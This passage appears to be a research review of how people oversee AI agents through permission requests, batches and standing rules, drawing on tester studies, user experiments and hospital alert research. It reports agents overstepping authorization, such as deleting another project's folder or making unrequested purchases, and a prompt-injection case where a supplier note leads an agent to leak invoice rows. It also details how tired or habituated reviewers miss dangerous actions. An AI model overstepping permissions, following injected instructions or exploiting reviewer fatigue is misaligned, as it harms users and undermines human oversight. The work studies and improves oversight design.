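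Agents that consulted the simulated user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may not have caused the difference, because the agents that asked may also have been the more cautious ones. The simulated user had instructions to refuse any unauthorized action the agent proposed, so q in the formula was close to 1. A real user would probably catch fewer of these actions.

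## Whether fewer requests get more careful answers

Batch review, daily digests and permission by category are all based on the assumption that attention is limited, so users should give better answers if an agent asks less often. In the previous section's formula, q is the chance that a user catches an unwanted action when the agent asks. The values used there, 0.5 for a fresh user and 0.1 for a tired one, were guesses. The best measurement so far, from programming agents, is much lower than 0.5 for a fresh user.

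### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The software changed only the text of the request, so nothing dangerous could run.

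143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved, and allowed six that a tester had refused.

These counts imply that the testers and the reviewer caught 137 of the same commands and that 110 got past both. If a refusal from either had been enough to stop a command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Having a person answer every request as well would therefore have raised the share stopped by less than one percentage point over the reviewer alone.

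The testers also got worse as they answered more requests. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the reviewer's rate stayed the same. This is the most direct evidence that approval fatigue affects people who supervise agents. Fewer requests might bring a user's refusal rate back from 5% to 17%. But fatigue can explain only a small part of the problem, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

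With these figures, tiring the user costs less than the previous section's example suggested. If 40 filing requests lower q from 0.17 to 0.05 for two $400 purchases, each with a 2% chance of being unwanted, the expected loss rises by $1.92. That adds about $0.05 to the cost of each filing request, instead of $0.16. Asking about the purchases is still just barely worthwhile, because at q = 0.05 each request prevents an expected loss of $0.40 and costs $0.30.

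The decline from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when that command appeared. Testers who had already answered 50 requests may have worked fastest and read least from the start.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the results in the article that announced it as the default. The testers had none of their own work to lose, and people might read more carefully when a command could wipe their own files. But people who know they are being evaluated are often more careful than usual. The article doesn't report how many harmless commands the reviewer blocked in this study, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval doesn't keep people safe, but points out that the reviewer would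 still have let 11% of the commands through.

### Approvals in everyday use

In Anthropic's August figures, Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests, compared with the 93% it had reported earlier. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. A plan is the closest thing in this data to a batch, since one answer covers many actions, and Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people scrutinize plans more.

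The same gap could arise even if users read plans and commands equally carefully. Suppose they catch 90% of unwanted plans and 90% of unwanted commands, and never refuse anything they want. They would reject 39% of plans if 43% were unwanted, and 3% of commands if 3.3% were unwanted. Users can find many more things to dislike in a plan, and they often reject one just to ask for a different approach. The tester study makes it hard to believe that users catch 90% of bad commands, but no comparable study has planted a mistake in a plan.

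In the flagged sessions described earlier, serious harm that the user hadn't requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%). But Anthropic's safety systems had picked out these sessions, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary use. They could also differ for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, if the systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, the auto mode percentage falls even though the number of harmful actions stays the same. The comparison also doesn't show whether people answer more carefully when they get fewer requests, because it compares people with an automated reviewer.

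### Code reviewers who approve more over time

Fatigue can also build up over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Each review concerned a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a person can approve, comment on or send back.

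The reviewers approved 30.1% of pull requests in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the share they sent back for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

Reviewers may have approved more because the agents' code improved, as developers updated all the main agents during the period. Some of the data count against this. Approval rose with the number of agent reviews a person had done, and the calendar date made little difference. The typical pull request didn't get smaller, and approval of code written by people fell in the same projects. But Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they can't rule out that the code improved. The change also varied by reviewer,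 with 52% becoming more approving and 28% less.

A pull request groups many edits into one decision, as batch review does, yet reviewers still commented less as they gained experience. They may have done so out of habit or justified trust.

Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust, so software shouldn't treat it as permission to stop asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* argues that prompts that are both excessive and uninformative drive users to allow everything. If people stop reading partly because the requests tell them nothing useful, sending fewer of the same kind will help only a little.

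### A simulation of a tired reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what happens when every extra request can make the next answer worse. The chance that a person judges a request correctly is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests the person has received so far and C is their capacity. They judge the first C requests perfectly. After that, reliability falls by 0.02 with each request until it reaches 0.2. With C at 25, the 45th request is 20 over capacity, so the person judges it with reliability 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6. From the 65th request on, reliability stays at 0.2.

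Turan applied this to 125 programming actions he had labelled by hand, 83 of which he considered dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Automatic rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and the software sent every action above a threshold to the simulated person. A dangerous action could get through if the software allowed it without asking or if the person approved it. Turan then varied the threshold to find the safest share of actions to send.

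| Capacity C | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the person sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Beyond a certain point, more oversight therefore makes the simulated system less safe. Turan says this result follows from his assumption about fatigue and isn't a finding about real people. He chose how quickly the reviewer's performance declines and how low it can fall. He also assumed that a fresh reviewer is perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early on.

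The benefit also depends on which requests the software drops. If the person saw all 125 actions in random order with C at 25, they would catch about 48% of the dangerous ones under the formula. If the software stopped asking about 45 actions chosen at random, the person would catch about 65% of the dangerous actions they still saw, but only 41% of all the dangerous actions, because nobody would check the other 45. Under this model, dropping requests at random always lets more dangerous actions through, so asking less makes the system safer only when the software can tell which actions are harmless.

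Deciding which actions are risky is difficult because people may disagree. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. Agreement among the roles, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The pragmatic role called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. Three roles played by a model are a weak substitute for people, so the kappa figure is only weak evidence of how much real users would differ.

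Attackers can exploit request volume too, since a user who has answered many requests is more likely to approve a harmful one.

The model does not specify whether a list of ten actions counts as one request or ten, which is the most important detail for batching. If it counts as one, 125 actions make only 13 requests, and a person with a capacity of 25 would judge every list perfectly. If it counts as ten, batching changes nothing. The model also does not include recovery, so a break between two sittings makes no difference.

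### Hospital alerts sorted by severity

Hospitals have tried for years to keep doctors from ignoring warnings. When a doctor orders two drugs that can interact badly, the ordering software shows an alert. The doctor can cancel one of the drugs or override the alert. The alert resembles a permission request, except that the doctor has already decided on the action.

Doctors seem to accept more drug interaction alerts when the alerts are sorted by severity. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 alerts at two hospitals. Both used the same service to detect interactions, but only one displayed severe and minor alerts differently. Doctors there accepted 29% of moderately severe alerts, compared with 10% at the other hospital. They also accepted all of the most severe alerts, compared with 34%, but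 the software didn't let them continue otherwise, so this difference isn't evidence of careful reading. The hospitals may also have differed in other ways.

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston provided a better test of volume alone when it hid its least severe drug interaction alerts in March 2016 (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018, *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*). The number of interaction alerts that interrupted doctors fell by half. Acceptance of the most severe alerts rose from 9.1% to 12.7%, and acceptance of the middle group from 6.9% to 9.2%. Doctors still overrode almost nine in ten of the most severe alerts. The gain may have been small partly because they still saw many other kinds of medication alert, so the total fell only from about 35 to 28 per 100 orders.

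*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) reports a similar change at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore. Among orders that set off a single alert, the hospital cut interaction alerts from 19,217 to 4,461 over five months. The acceptance rate rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. Even this may overstate the benefit, because the 2.1% includes the less important alerts that the hospital then removed. If doctors had always accepted severe alerts more often, the rate would have risen without anyone reading more carefully.

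The hospital had also hoped that doctors would pay more attention to its other alerts, but acceptance of duplicate-drug warnings stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy warnings fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. This is some evidence against the claim that removing routine requests frees attention for everything else.

But an override isn't always a mistake. At a hospital described in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409 very severe alerts, but pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. Many alerts were false alarms. Similarly, a user who approves 97% of an agent's requests may be right about nearly all of them.

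### The hospital that put its alerts in one list

The Boston hospital also accidentally tested something close to batch review when it replaced its own record system with a commercial one in May 2015. The old system showed an interaction alert as soon as the doctor selected a drug, and the doctor had to answer each alert separately. The new system showed all the alerts together when the doctor signed the orders, and the doctor could override them all with one click.

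Wright and colleagues compared alerts for the same drug pairs before and after the change. Doctors accepted 29.6% of alerts about citalopram with omeprazole before the change and 8.9% after. For ciprofloxacin with warfarin, the rate fell from 31.7% to 17.9%. Since the drug pairs were the same, the drop can't simply mean that the new alerts were less important.

But the hospital changed several things at once. Interaction alerts rose from about 2 per 100 orders to about 11, doctors no longer had to give a reason for overriding one, and severe alerts looked much like minor ones. The alerts also appeared after the doctor had done most of the work. Wright and colleagues think such workflow differences, including the weaker separation by severity, mattered more than the number of alerts, but they didn't measure the effect of the list separately.

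Still, the new system had a long list, similar-looking items and one button for everything, all of which make batches risky. A designer who groups an agent's actions can avoid all three. Doctors in these hospitals responded much better where serious alerts stood out than after the hospital only halved the number of alerts, though the comparison is loose because the studies had different designs.

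### Rare mistakes among harmless items

Experiments on visual search suggest why people overlook the one bad item in an otherwise good list. Participants look for a target in a series of pictures, such as a letter T among Ls or a weapon in an X-rayed bag, and say whether it is there. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original result, in which Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of the pictures, and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

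*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets are rare, people become much more inclined to answer that nothing is there, but their ability to tell targets from other objects doesn't reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists and baggage screeners show the effect too. The true effect may be smaller than the average, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias.

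The effect was also stronger when participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. Users of agents rarely get feedback that quickly, so they may be less affected than people in some of these experiments.

Studies of tasks closer to reading a list of actions found similar results. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people handle 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling images in blocks missed a larger share of the positive cases when a block contained fewer of them. In one experiment, they missed more than half when positive cases made up 10% of a block, and combining several people's answers didn't remove the effect.

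These findings mean that users may become worse at reviewing an agent's actions as the agent becomes more accurate. At 99% accuracy, as in the earlier example, about 40% of 50-item lists contain a mistake. At 99.9%, only about 5% do, so a user who checks 20 lists will typically find nothing wrong in 19 of them. By then, the user has learned to expect no mistakes but still has to search 50 lines to find one. This is a reason to avoid large batches of mostly harmless items.

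Asking about the 50 actions one at a time wouldn't avoid the problem, because only one request in a thousand would be wrong. Removing harmless items from the list would help more. If one of the assistant's 60 daily actions is a mistake, it makes up 1.7% of a list of all 60. If the assistant files email and changes the user's private calendar without asking, the user has 13 actions left to review. A mistake among those 13 makes up 7.7% of the list, but the user wouldn't see a mistake among the other 47.

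Making each batch smaller may not be enough. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several remedies for missed rare targets that failed in earlier experiments, including showing half of the objects at a time and making people wait before answering. They instead mixed in extra pictures that always contained a target, and told people afterwards where it was. Participants then found more of the real rare targets, but mainly those that resembled the planted ones.

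An agent's software could plant a fake deletion in a list in the same way, with no real file behind it, and reveal it after the user answered. The results of Becker and colleagues suggest this might help the user spot real deletions but not a message accepting the wrong job offer. It would also give the user more items to read.

Some indirect evidence favors shorter review sessions. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search 1,420 pictures, with a target in either 10% or half of them. A randomly chosen quarter of the pictures was followed by a question about whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. A user who spends five minutes on a queue has less time to drift off than someone who searches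 1,420 pictures, but the study didn't compare short sessions with long ones.

### The missing experiment

The case for sending fewer requests is strongest when the software removes those that rarely matter and makes the serious ones look different. Anthropic's testers became less careful as requests accumulated, and doctors accepted slightly more of the serious alerts after their hospital hid minor ones. In both settings, people still missed or dismissed most of the serious warnings, so a designer can't assume that a user who gets only three requests a day will read them all.

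No study has yet directly compared separate requests with a list. The claim that people answer more carefully when requests are grouped in a list is inferred from research on volume, plans and hospital alerts. The findings on rare mistakes are evidence against this claim when lists are long.

An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could give several hundred people the same 60 actions, with the same few planted mistakes, and randomly assign each person to review them as separate requests, in lists of 10 or in one list of 60. People reviewing lists would answer each item separately, so they could refuse a mistake without refusing the rest. The researchers should count both missed mistakes and wrongly refused actions, since people can catch every mistake by refusing everything. They should also include mistakes that are visible only across several actions, such as a double booking,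 because a list should help most with those.

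## Whether people settle decisions in advance

Standing rules let users choose which requests they stop getting, but only "allow" and "never" rules settle decisions in advance. A user who fills in the settings page but chooses "ask" for everything will still get most of the requests.

In August 2026, Ting Yan tested what people do with this choice. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports both this experiment and the test of software that sorts tools into categories.

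### An 18-action day

Yan recruited US residents who didn't work in the software industry, and 113 remained after exclusions. Everyone supervised the same simulated assistant as it sorted their inbox in the morning, got them to the airport in the afternoon and finished their trip plans in the evening. The day's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass that nobody had asked for. Every request described the action in plain words, including the amount, recipient or data involved.

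The three groups made their decisions differently:

- 34 people allowed or denied every action.
- 44 people had an automated reviewer. It allowed eight of the required actions and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven cases of overreach.
- 35 people first set a rule for each of Yan's four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deletion, and private information. Five of the 18 actions fell outside these categories and ran without a request.

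| | Asked every time | Automated reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the people who answered every request (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the reviewer, but that difference was no longer reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. Most required actions went ahead in all three groups.

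The rules also saved less effort than you would expect from the drop in requests. Rule-writers got 7.1 fewer requests than people who were asked every time, but five of the requests they avoided were for actions that no category covered, so the rules settled only about two actions per person. The 13-second difference in total time could easily be due to chance. Writing the rules took about 31 of the rule-writers' 129 seconds, so a second day under the same rules might take about 98 seconds, and the savings could grow with longer use.

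People in all three groups felt in control, and their ratings didn't differ reliably. Someone who has just written four rules may therefore feel well protected when they aren't.

### Where the overreach got through

The 35 rule-writers set 140 rules. They chose "ask" for 114, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the rule-writers chose "ask" for all four categories.

The rule-writers each faced seven cases of overreach, 245 in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 were sent to people as requests for approval, and they approved 133. So of the 148 overreach actions that ran, 133 had a person's explicit approval.

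Rule-writers approved a larger share of each action than people who were asked every time:

| Overreach action | Approved when asked every time | Approved by rule-writers who were asked |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
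| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |

If the rule-writers had approved 40.3% of these requests, as the first group did, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than the first group blocked. The shortfall therefore came from how people answered requests.

The approval rates aren't fully comparable, because rule-writers saw a request only if they had chosen "ask". The most cautious people, who chose "never", are therefore missing from the last column. This could explain much of the gap for private data, where ten people chose "never", but it explains less of the gap for spending. Even if all four people who didn't choose "ask" for spending had refused the lounge pass, 54% of the group would have approved it, compared with 32% of those who were asked every time.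 Perhaps people relax once they have set some rules, but the study can't show that.

Overreach isn't always unwelcome, either. Yan defined it as going beyond the assigned task, and nearly everyone allowed the call to the airport. Some people may have liked the idea of a lounge pass. However, participants had answered questions about similar cases before the day began, and the rule-writers approved 24 of the 56 requests for things they had said the assistant should never do.

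The day was also a simulation, so nobody lost money or privacy by saying yes. Yan assigned people to the groups at random at first, but later added participants only to the rule-writing group. These additions probably didn't create the result, because the gap was even larger, at 25.0 points, in the original random sample, which had only 16 rule-writers. The groups differed in the timing and scope of their decisions as well as in who wrote the rules, so the experiment compares three whole designs and can't isolate the effect of any one difference.

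### Reluctant users or broad categories

According to Yan, people know they want to decide case by case but are unwilling or unable to turn that preference into a rule that binds the agent. "Ask" doesn't block anything, although it looks like a cautious compromise between "allow" and "never".

Yan also considers another explanation, that the categories may have been too broad for a sensible person to settle. One rule covered both a reply to a dinner host and a public post about the user's travels, so "allow" would have let the post through and "never" would have stopped the reply. The assistant with 60 actions a day would have a worse problem with private information, since it has to read emails to file them. "Ask" could bring back all 40 filing requests, and "never" would stop the filing.

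The participants' earlier answers help to separate these explanations. Before the simulated day, each person had judged two examples in every category:

| Answers to the two examples | Cases among rule-writers | Became an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Different | 66 | 53 |
| "Ask me first" both times | 52 | 51 |
| "Do it automatically" both times, or "never" both times | 22 | 10 |

Broad categories are a good explanation for the first row, because people wanted different things within one category. They are a poorer explanation for the second row, where people wanted to be asked even about specific cases. The third row fits Yan's reading best, because people had given the same firm answer twice but often didn't make it a rule. Fewer than half of the 114 "ask" rules came from mixed answers, though two examples are a rough measure of what a person wants.

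The private-data category also suggests that breadth doesn't explain everything. Both of its actions were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping anything useful. Yet 23 of the 35 rule-writers chose "ask". If everyone had chosen "never" for this category, the group would have blocked about 54% of all overreach instead of 40%. But the participants didn't know which actions would come up that day, and someone might reasonably want an assistant to look up a bank payment the following week.

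A smaller study gives better evidence that the breadth of a permission matters. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) tested ConLeash, a program that offers narrow permissions while the agent works. For example, if an agent asks to search a sales folder, the user can permanently allow searches in that folder without allowing them everywhere. ConLeash describes each action by where its data comes from, where the data goes, how sensitive it is and what the action changes. A later action goes ahead without a new prompt only if it stays within the permission on all four.

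Sixteen people tried both ConLeash and ordinary permission requests. They chose "always allow" in 46.3% of decisions when the permission was narrow, but in only 13.3% when it covered a whole tool. Existing permissions then let 41.9% of the agent's actions through without a request. People seem willing to decide in advance when the rule is narrow and they are looking at a real case. However, the participants were mostly regular users of AI agents, and Li and colleagues don't report whether participants refused more of the unwanted actions, so the study doesn't yet show that narrow rules protect users.

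### Developers who allow almost everything

Many programmers do settle some decisions in advance. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting it run some operating system commands without asking. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic also reports that 62% had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands.

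Most of the rules seem to be very broad. Anthropic says 5% allow any command at all, while another 43% allow everything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly the same thing. Anthropic doesn't say whether these are shares of all users, in which case almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one, or only of users with a rule, in which case about half did.

Timing may explain part of the contrast with Yan's participants, who set their rules before seeing any requests and so had no interruptions to stop. Programmers often write a rule after the same request has interrupted them many times. In the ConLeash study, 13 of the 16 participants said they normally used "always allow" just to dismiss requests. A rule made for that reason settles the decision, but it reflects irritation as much as a judgment about risk.

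Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers to see what broad permissions miss. In 291 of 1,435 actions, the agent went beyond what the developer had first authorized. In one session, it had permission to work on one project but deleted a folder belonging to another. A permission for the whole tool would have allowed all 291 actions. ConLeash caught 278. Claude Code's automated reviewer stopped six, but the researchers note that it checks for dangerous actions, not for departures from earlier consent. Many of the 291 were probably harmless, and asking about all of them would have interrupted the developers for about one action in five.

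### What developers say they would refuse

Developers describe much firmer limits than these settings suggest. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 61.7% said they would never let an agent access sensitive data, 58.9% would never let it access email or other personal information, and 56.1% would never grant it administrator rights. Only 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time.

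Participants' willingness to grant a permission depended heavily on the circumstances. A clearly limited scope made 81.3% of participants more likely to grant it, and an isolated environment made 82.2% of them more likely to. If the request didn't fit the task, 67.3% were less likely to agree. More than half wanted finer control over what agents could access.

A developer can hold these views and still have a rule that contradicts them. Someone who allows every Python command also allows a script that reads saved passwords, perhaps without realizing it. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and the agent changed others too.

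The survey relied on self-reports from volunteers, who weren't the same people as Anthropic's users, so the two sets of figures can't be used to measure how often individuals contradict themselves. The answers also concern programming. A rule against reading email is reasonable for a coding agent, but it would prevent a personal assistant from doing most of its work.

### First answers on Android phones

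Phone makers faced a similar choice a decade ago. Older versions of Android required users to accept all of an app's permissions when they installed it. Android 6 instead prompted users the first time an app tried to access something sensitive, such as the phone's location, and applied the answer to later requests.

Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified phones for a week (*Android Permissions Remystified*, 2015). Apps requested the most sensitive permissions about every 20 seconds, far too often to ask the user each time. Three-quarters of all permission requests came when the user had no sign that the app was running. When participants later looked at screenshots of their activity, they said they would have blocked 35% of the requests. A person who lets a map app use their location while driving may not want it to do so at night with the screen off.

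*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger study of how well a person's first answer predicts later ones. For about a month, 131 people used modified phones and answered a daily prompt about whether they would have allowed a recent request. Their answers had no effect. The first answer typically matched about 84% of later ones. It matched 93% for the 53% of participants who allowed nearly everything or refused nearly everything, but only 64% for the other 47%, whose answers depended more on the circumstances.

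More detailed rules didn't help much:

| What each rule covered | Questions per person | Later answers matched |
|---|---|---|
| One type of permission, for all apps | 4 | 82% |
| One type of permission, for one app | 12 | 85% |
| The same, with separate rules for when the app was visible or hidden | 16 | 83% |

Asking three times as many questions therefore improved the match by only about three percentage points, so dividing up broad categories may not fix them. A narrower rule helps only if it follows a distinction the user cares about, such as who receives a message, and that distinction may differ between users.

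### Predicting the answer

If people won't write rules, software could try to infer their answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 200 people whether an assistant could share particular data with particular tools, such as a Social Security number with a tax service. Participants could say yes or no, for that occasion only or permanently.

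Participants chose "always share" 33.8% of the time and "never share" 10.7%, so they settled about 45% of the decisions permanently, compared with 19% of the rules in Yan's study. The questions were much narrower than Yan's, which again suggests that people are less willing to settle broad questions in advance. Trust also mattered. When the assistant asked for data it didn't need, the proportion of participants who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2% to 25.6%.

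Wu and colleagues then built a model that predicts a person's answers from their earlier ones and from those of people with similar preferences. Its predictions were correct 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time in the 25.9% of cases where its confidence was highest. Its accuracy was 66.9% with no earlier answers from the person and rose to 77.7% with answers about one to four tasks.

In the test data, 69% of answers were "always share", so a program that always shared would have beaten the model with no history. With a full history, the model made about half as many errors as that program, but it would still have shared data in 15.2% of cases where the person had said "never". It did worst on payment details (59.1%) and personal identification numbers (61.9%), mostly because it refused to share data that people would have shared.

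The test also left out every answer that applied to only one occasion. In those cases, people had declined to make a permanent decision, much like Yan's "ask" rules. The model can predict a settled preference, but the test doesn't show whether it can detect when someone hasn't settled on one and the software would still need to ask.

### Repairing the rules

Yan proposes that software look for patterns in a user's answers and suggest a narrower rule, such as the earlier exception for messages to the user's sister. This combines a narrow rule with a recent example, the two conditions under which people in the ConLeash study were most willing to commit.

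Software that suggests rules based on past approvals may learn from approvals users gave without thinking, a problem Salerno and colleagues warn about. In Yan's results, rule-writers approved 32 of the assistant's 46 requests to read their bank transactions or private messages, so software looking for a pattern might suggest allowing all such access. Requiring the user to confirm a suggestion makes it safer, but a tired user may confirm that too. The software could wait until the start of the next day to offer the suggestion, and could ignore approvals made within a second or two of the request.

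*Hedwig* (2026) describes a programming agent that learns from a developer's past decisions when to check in, and briefly explains why each time it does. The agent stores firm limits separately from the guidance it has learned, which should help prevent a week of careless approvals from weakening a "never" rule.

Many narrow rules also become hard to manage. With *AC4A* (2026), a user can type a request for the agent to have access to the calendar for July, and a language model turns it into a precise permission for the user to check. But permissions can overlap. If one covers October and another covers the whole year, removing the October permission doesn't stop the agent from reading October's appointments. The software should therefore show what the agent can still access after a change, as well as the remaining rules.

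A preview could address the opposite problem, that people don't know what a rule will do when they choose it. Yan suggests showing typical actions that would come back as requests and estimating how many there would be. A person about to choose "ask" for all four categories in the experiment could have seen that they would get 13 requests that day. For an "allow" rule, the software could check last month's log and show that the rule would have permitted 14 purchases, the largest for $212. Nobody has tested whether such previews change people's choices, and a log can't show kinds of mistakes the agent hasn't made yet.

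Expiry dates limit the damage from a rule that no longer fits. Permission to book travel, for example, could end with the trip. ConLeash can't yet express even "allow for today", and none of these studies measured the effect of expiry. But twenty rules that each last 30 days would produce a renewal request every day and a half on average, and people may renew them as carelessly as they approve anything else. It would be better to let unused rules lapse silently and ask only about those that allow spending, sending or deletion.

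One-time exceptions should make it easier to choose "never". In Yan's experiment, "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the day's tasks required, and a user who fears this has good reason to choose "ask" instead. With an exception, someone who forbids deletion could tell the assistant to delete one duplicate itinerary and leave the rule in place for everything else. The user has to initiate the exception, because if the agent can request one every time it meets a "never" rule, the user will have to answer requests again.

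## What an honest request or report has to show

A user who makes a one-time exception to let the assistant delete a duplicate itinerary usually takes the assistant's word that the file is a duplicate. Batches, digests and standing rules also depend on the assistant's descriptions. A description can be true and still be the wrong evidence, and *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person in the loop is not a meaningful control if they get the wrong evidence or arrive after the important change.

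### True statements that mislead

Suppose a batch contains the line "Tidy 41 items", which covers 40 emails to file and one document, contract_final.pdf, to delete permanently. "Tidy" is arguably a fair word for both, but a user who pictures emails moving into folders would approve the deletion without realizing it. A standing rule can be vague in the same way. Someone who allows the assistant to "manage email" may be thinking only of filing, while the rule also lets it send and delete messages.

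*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reproduces a permission request that Codex made after a user asked it to replace one word in one file. The request showed a long, cryptic command and included an option to approve it and stop asking about "sed -i", which edits files directly. That option named neither the file nor the word, so it could cover far more than the edit the user wanted.

Even if a digest accurately lists 60 actions, the user may overlook one deletion among 59 trivial items. A heading such as "60 actions completed, 0 errors" makes this more likely, although it's true if the deletion went as the assistant intended.

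Side effects are easy to leave out because the assistant may not count them as part of the action. "Moved Thursday's meeting to Friday" leaves out the emails the calendar sent to eight people, and "Ordered printer ink, $38" leaves out the monthly deliveries the shop also signed the user up for. The user needs these facts to decide whether to undo the action and to know what undoing it would involve, such as sending eight more emails if the meeting is moved back.

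The file study's 31 reports of uninformative requests show that this problem occurs in practice, though some may not describe accidents. Of the study's 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 identify a weakness that wasn't shown to have hurt anyone.

### When every step is allowed

Even accurate descriptions of single actions can miss harm that comes from how the actions combine. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent then does three things:

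1. It reads a supplier's note that contains hidden instructions.
2. It follows them and copies individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
3. It asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Sending the file still breaks the user's instruction because of what the agent put in it earlier. A request that shows only the sending step gives the user no way to notice the problem. A full log contains the missing fact, but the user has to find it and work out why it matters.

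Hossain and colleagues designed a request screen that makes this connection for the user. It follows four principles:

- Repeat the user's original restriction word for word, so they don't have to remember it.
- Show the exact tool, file and recipient from the software's own record, not the agent's paraphrase, and check again if any of them change after the review.
- Describe the combined effect in one statement. Here, the attachment comes from raw invoice rows, and sending it would give it to the auditor.
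- Link each claim to the recorded events that support it, and show missing evidence as missing.

The screen doesn't label the action a violation. The user compares the effect with the restriction and decides.

In the background, a program records what the agent does and where the contents of each file came from. If the agent reads two files and then writes a third, the program treats both as sources of the third, even if the agent copied from only one. This can raise needless suspicion, but it keeps sensitive sources from being left out of the history. Before an important action, the program compares the likely effect with the user's instructions and labels the action as allowed, a violation or unknown.

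Of 120 test cases that broke the user's instructions, the program flagged 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised false alarms in five of 120 harmless cases. In a separate test, the program blocked every action it labelled a violation or "unknown". One agent then carried out forbidden actions in six of 120 attacked runs, down from 52, and completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104.

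These results depend on a complete record. When part of the record was missing, the program detected 63.8% of the violations that spanned several steps, down from 86.2%. The record of a personal assistant's actions may often have similar gaps when the assistant works through several companies' services.

### What 80 reviewers approved

Hossain and colleagues also tested the screen on 80 unpaid volunteers, with 20 people using each of four kinds of request. Each person made 12 decisions (960 in all), half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

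| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
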